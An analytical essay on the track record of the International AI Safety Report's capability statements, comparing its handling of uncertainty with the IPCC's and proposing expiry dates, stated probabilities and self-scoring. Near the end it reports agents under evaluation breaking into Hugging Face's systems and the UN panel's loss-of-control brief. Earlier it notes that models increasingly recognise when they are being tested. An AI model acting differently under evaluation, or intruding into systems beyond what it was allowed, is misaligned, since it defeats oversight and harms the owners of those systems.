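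Rules about which sources a report can use may matter more in future, because a review of published work will miss more if companies keep more of their best models to themselves. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a new UN body, reported that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded their own risk thresholds, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

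Looser rules can also let errors through. In 2007 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, wrote that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim came from a report by the conservation group WWF, and the IPCC withdrew it in 2010.

The report is vague in places partly because it was drafted by agreement. In the January edition, Bengio wrote that in many cases the report "does not put forward confident views", because scientists had not yet reached a consensus on the risks. The clearest example is the range it gives for progress, from slow to extremely rapid. By contrast, Bengio wrote the Chair's note in his own name, and it is one of the boldest passages about the pace of progress.

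But agreement did not remove every bold claim. Lists of what "most experts agree" on still included claims that AI "cannot" do certain things. Perhaps reviewers objected more to claims that AI would soon do something than to claims that it could not do it yet. Outsiders would need the drafts and the reviewers' comments to check this. The IPCC publishes both for its reports, but Bengio's team appears not to have.

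Present-tense wording is a much better explanation of the record. Most of the failed statements about what AI could not do were true or defensible when published. The main exception was the January claim about controlling robots. But wording cannot be the whole explanation, because some explicit projections were also too low. Bengio's projections of algorithmic efficiency for the end of 2026, for example, were lower than benchmark evidence later indicated.

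The remaining explanation is surprise. Most outside forecasters also underestimated AI's technical progress, often by more than the reports did. Another test is the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which came out on 1 July 2026 and cites data from as late as 28 May. It still listed "executing complex or multi-step projects" among AI's limitations, about two months before the Navier–Stokes proof.

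This test is not fully independent, because Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and several of its other members had worked on his reports. Not everyone was surprised, either, as a minority of forecasters came close on some questions. Still, surprise and present-tense wording explain more of the record than the other three causes. The writers did not know when their statements would stop being true, and the present tense gave readers little reason to ask.

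### How climate scientists express uncertainty

The reports did not adopt the IPCC's calibrated terms, which would have told readers how sure the writers were:

| IPCC term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
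| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 97% chance is both "likely" and "extremely likely", and the IPCC expects authors to choose the more precise term. The IPCC also has a separate scale for confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree.

The confidence scale would have been useful for the interim report's statements that there was no strong evidence of a danger. A rating beside each statement would have shown a hurried reader that the finding on hacking was based on more research than the one on biological weapons.

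### The side of least drama

Estimates can be biased even when they are expressed in calibrated language. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They attribute this to the norms of science, which reward restraint and scepticism. A scientist who raises a false alarm may also lose more credibility than one who is too cautious.

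Sea level is one of their main examples. Satellites measured a rise of about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate had been under 2 millimetres. Another example is the West Antarctic ice sheet. The IPCC's 2007 report gave a headline range of 18 to 59 centimetres for the rise in sea level by the end of the century. That range left out the most alarming possibility, that ice would flow faster in the future, because scientists did not yet have models of that process that they trusted.

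Temperature projections are evidence against a general bias. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 and found that ten matched the warming that followed. Some of the others were wrong because they relied on inaccurate forecasts of emissions. To test the physics separately, the paper also compared the warming per unit of "forcing", the extra heating that greenhouse gases and other influences cause. On that measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

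The two findings are compatible. Physicists understand the link between greenhouse gases and average temperature well, but in 2007 they could not model a collapsing ice sheet with any confidence. Caution could affect the estimate more where no trusted model existed.

In this respect AI capabilities are more like the ice sheet. Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next word, but not whether it can prove a famous theorem. The least-drama argument therefore implies that a committee would set its estimates of AI too low, as Bengio's often did. But forecasters paid for accuracy also guessed too low, and they had no scientific reputation for restraint to protect. Professional caution may have contributed to the errors, but they would probably have occurred without it.

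The comparison with the IPCC only partly applies, because an IPCC assessment can stay broadly accurate for years, while a list of what AI cannot do may be out of date before the next edition. The cutoff for new papers in the IPCC's 2021 report on physical science was 31 January, and the report came out on 9 August. At a typical rate of 0.2°C a decade, the world warms by about 0.01°C in that time, so the delay hardly matters.

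Climate scientists can also separate errors in the inputs from errors in the model, because they measure greenhouse gases directly. The AI equivalent would be to separate errors about computing power from errors about what developers can do with it, but companies keep much of the necessary data secret. AI developers also keep changing the methods behind any trend in capabilities, whereas the physical laws behind a climate model stay the same.

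### The evidence dilemma

Bengio recognised much of this problem in January 2025, when he described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers often have to act on AI before they have much scientific evidence. If they act early, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, a risk may arrive before they are ready. His example was cheating with AI in schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

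The dilemma gets worse the longer a safeguard takes to prepare. Suppose a government waits until agents can do a full day's work and then needs 18 months to put a safeguard in place. If the length of the tasks agents can do doubles every seven months, they will be able to do about six days' work by the time the safeguard is ready. If it doubles every 4.3 months, the figure will be about 18 days.

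Bengio described two kinds of policy that could reduce the dilemma. One is the early-warning system. The other requires developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, so a lack of evidence delays the developer instead of the government. Both depend on tests that can detect the danger, but in the 2026 edition Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become better at recognising when someone was testing them.

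The idea of an evidence dilemma was a sound warning not to treat missing evidence as reassurance, but governments could not use it to judge how long any particular statement would remain safe to rely on.

### Key Updates, scenarios and forecasts

The Key Updates were meant to shorten the wait between yearly editions. In the foreword to the first one, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could change significantly within months, and sometimes within weeks.

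The first update did shorten the wait. It covered AI's olympiad gold about three months after the event, while readers of the full editions had to wait until February 2026. But the updates were short reports on new developments and did not revise the January text, so an official still using that edition had to work out which of its statements no longer held. Speed also had a drawback, because the error about DARPA's contest first appeared in the first update.

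For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute. The four scenarios for 2030 are easier to check than "slow" or "rapid", because each describes what AI could do and compares its progress with an earlier technology:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does some tasks that take people hours, but is unreliable and loses track of longer ones | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
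| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant but cannot readily learn new skills | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks that take people a month | Five decades of faster computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or beats people at mental work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Detailed descriptions like these are more useful because events can prove them wrong. By the autumn of 2026, AI had gone beyond the first scenario in mathematics, where agents had completed very long proofs. The scenario still fitted some office work. The OECD called all four scenarios plausible but gave no probabilities, so a government still could not tell which to plan for first.

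The forecasts came closer to answering that. AI forecasting specialists gave a 20% chance of a sudden acceleration in progress, while superforecasters gave 8%. Estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Governments can use conditional forecasts like this to decide what to watch for, even after the main forecast goes out of date.

### Critics who thought the reports went too far

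In 2024, Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, dissented over the interim report's "excessively negative" tone. His objection concerned AI's effects, and a report can exaggerate AI's harms while underestimating its abilities, so the dissent doesn't conflict with the evidence that the reports understated AI's capabilities. It does suggest that the drafting process did not remove everything dramatic, at least in his opinion.

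Other critics accept that AI is advancing quickly but think people overstate its near-term effects on society. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue a version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will have to change before it can have its full effect, and that the speed of this change will determine how soon that happens. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence.

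These critics also worked on the International AI Safety Report. Kapoor and Bommasani belonged to the writing group for both full editions, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Their involvement makes it less likely that the sceptical passages were included only as a courtesy to outsiders.

The early evidence on jobs gives their argument some support. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a relative fall in employment of about 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. If the same technology has such different effects in two countries, institutions probably matter as well as capabilities. But the difference could also come from which workers each study covered.

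Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. The reports' statements fit this pattern, since those about mathematics and software flaws did not hold up, while those about housework and truthfulness still stand.

Part of this gap may come from how researchers collect evidence. A computer can confirm a proof within a day, but judging a business plan or a legal strategy may take years. If AI improved equally at both, researchers would still notice the progress in mathematics first. The difference in performance is probably real, because METR's staff directly judged AI's attempts at designing useful tests and found them poor. But because it takes longer to prove that AI has mastered an open-ended task, the reports' statements about such tasks look more durable than they are.

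### What would help readers most

Stated probabilities would let readers weigh a judgement and let others score its accuracy. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that readers took the IPCC's terms, such as "very likely", to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced this misreading.

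If the experts had given probabilities, the next panel could measure how large their errors were and adjust for them. Giving probabilities would not have made the experts better at forecasting, though. A government that relied on the superforecasters' odds of olympiad gold, for example, would have been badly misled.

**Expiry dates** would deal directly with the problem of present-tense wording. Roughly half of the interim report's main statements about what AI could not do, or had not been shown to do, had failed after 28 months. If statements fail at a constant rate, the share still holding after t months is

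share = 0.5^(t/28).

About 74% of the statements would still hold after a year. Keeping the share above 90% would require rechecking the list after about four months. The calculation is crude, because several statements failed together in 2026. A sensible expiry date would also depend on the subject, and would be earlier for mathematics than for household robots. Each statement could also include the result that would lead to its withdrawal, such as an agent completing a week-long project without help.

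**Continuous updating** takes more resources. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's submission on the planned UN panel, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposed that working groups publish half-yearly reports, updates six months later and special reports on timely topics, with the reports appearing first as preliminary drafts. Climate scientists already do something similar. Since 2023, Piers Forster and colleagues have published yearly updates of the IPCC's main measurements, using the IPCC's own methods, so governments don't have to wait for the next full assessment.

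In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody maintained a comprehensive, continuously updated account of AI capabilities. They described existing reviews, including their own, as "static snapshots". A live document would fix that, but each change would need review, and officials would need to know which version each decision had relied on. It would also mostly address delay, which caused few of the report's errors.

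Publishing a score of a report's own past judgements takes little work, and *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) already does it. The IPCC's 2013 report compared the panel's earlier temperature projections with what had happened. The International AI Safety Report could do the same by reprinting the previous edition's list of things AI could not do and grading each item. Writers who know they will be graded might choose safer statements, so an outside group should pick which ones to score.

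Expiry dates and self-scoring look like the best first steps. They need no new evidence or agreement about the future, and readers would know which sentences to stop using. Probabilities would help more with high-stakes decisions, but the experts would first have to show that their estimates are reliable.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel in August 2025, and the panel first met in March 2026. Its 40 members come from all regions and serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it.

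The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI represents "a broad consensus among its members", though no member has to endorse every point. In Bengio's reports, the Chair settles disputes, so drafting by agreement could be a bigger problem for the Panel. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, sees an example in the Panel's definition of AI. The definition describes what the systems do without mentioning the people who build them, and Salvaggio argues that this attempt at neutrality hides who is responsible.

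The UN panel's wider membership may also give its reports more weight with countries that had no nominee on Bengio's panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that scientific panels need political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility, and lose authority if they fail to balance the two. The UN panel also covers education, democracy and human rights, which Seoighe had wanted the earlier reports to cover, but its mandate excludes military AI.

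The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans yearly reports, with the next due to inform a meeting of governments in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. Between reports, it publishes thematic briefs. The first concerned an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief on 21 September, about two months after the incident. The panel released an unedited version to publish it that quickly.

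The brief shows how a panel can revisit a judgement between yearly reports. In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that current AI lacked the capabilities for a "loss of control", meaning that it would operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The UN panel used a broader definition, which covers any case where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. It found that stopping the July incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. Because the definitions differ, the brief does not overturn the February statement, but it gives policymakers a reason to stop relying on that statement alone.

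The preliminary report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also indicates in which direction some of its figures are likely to be wrong, which is more useful than a general warning that evidence goes out of date. After citing the tests that compared agents with engineers over two and eight hours, it adds that AI has improved since then, so the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". The executive summary does not, however, give probabilities.
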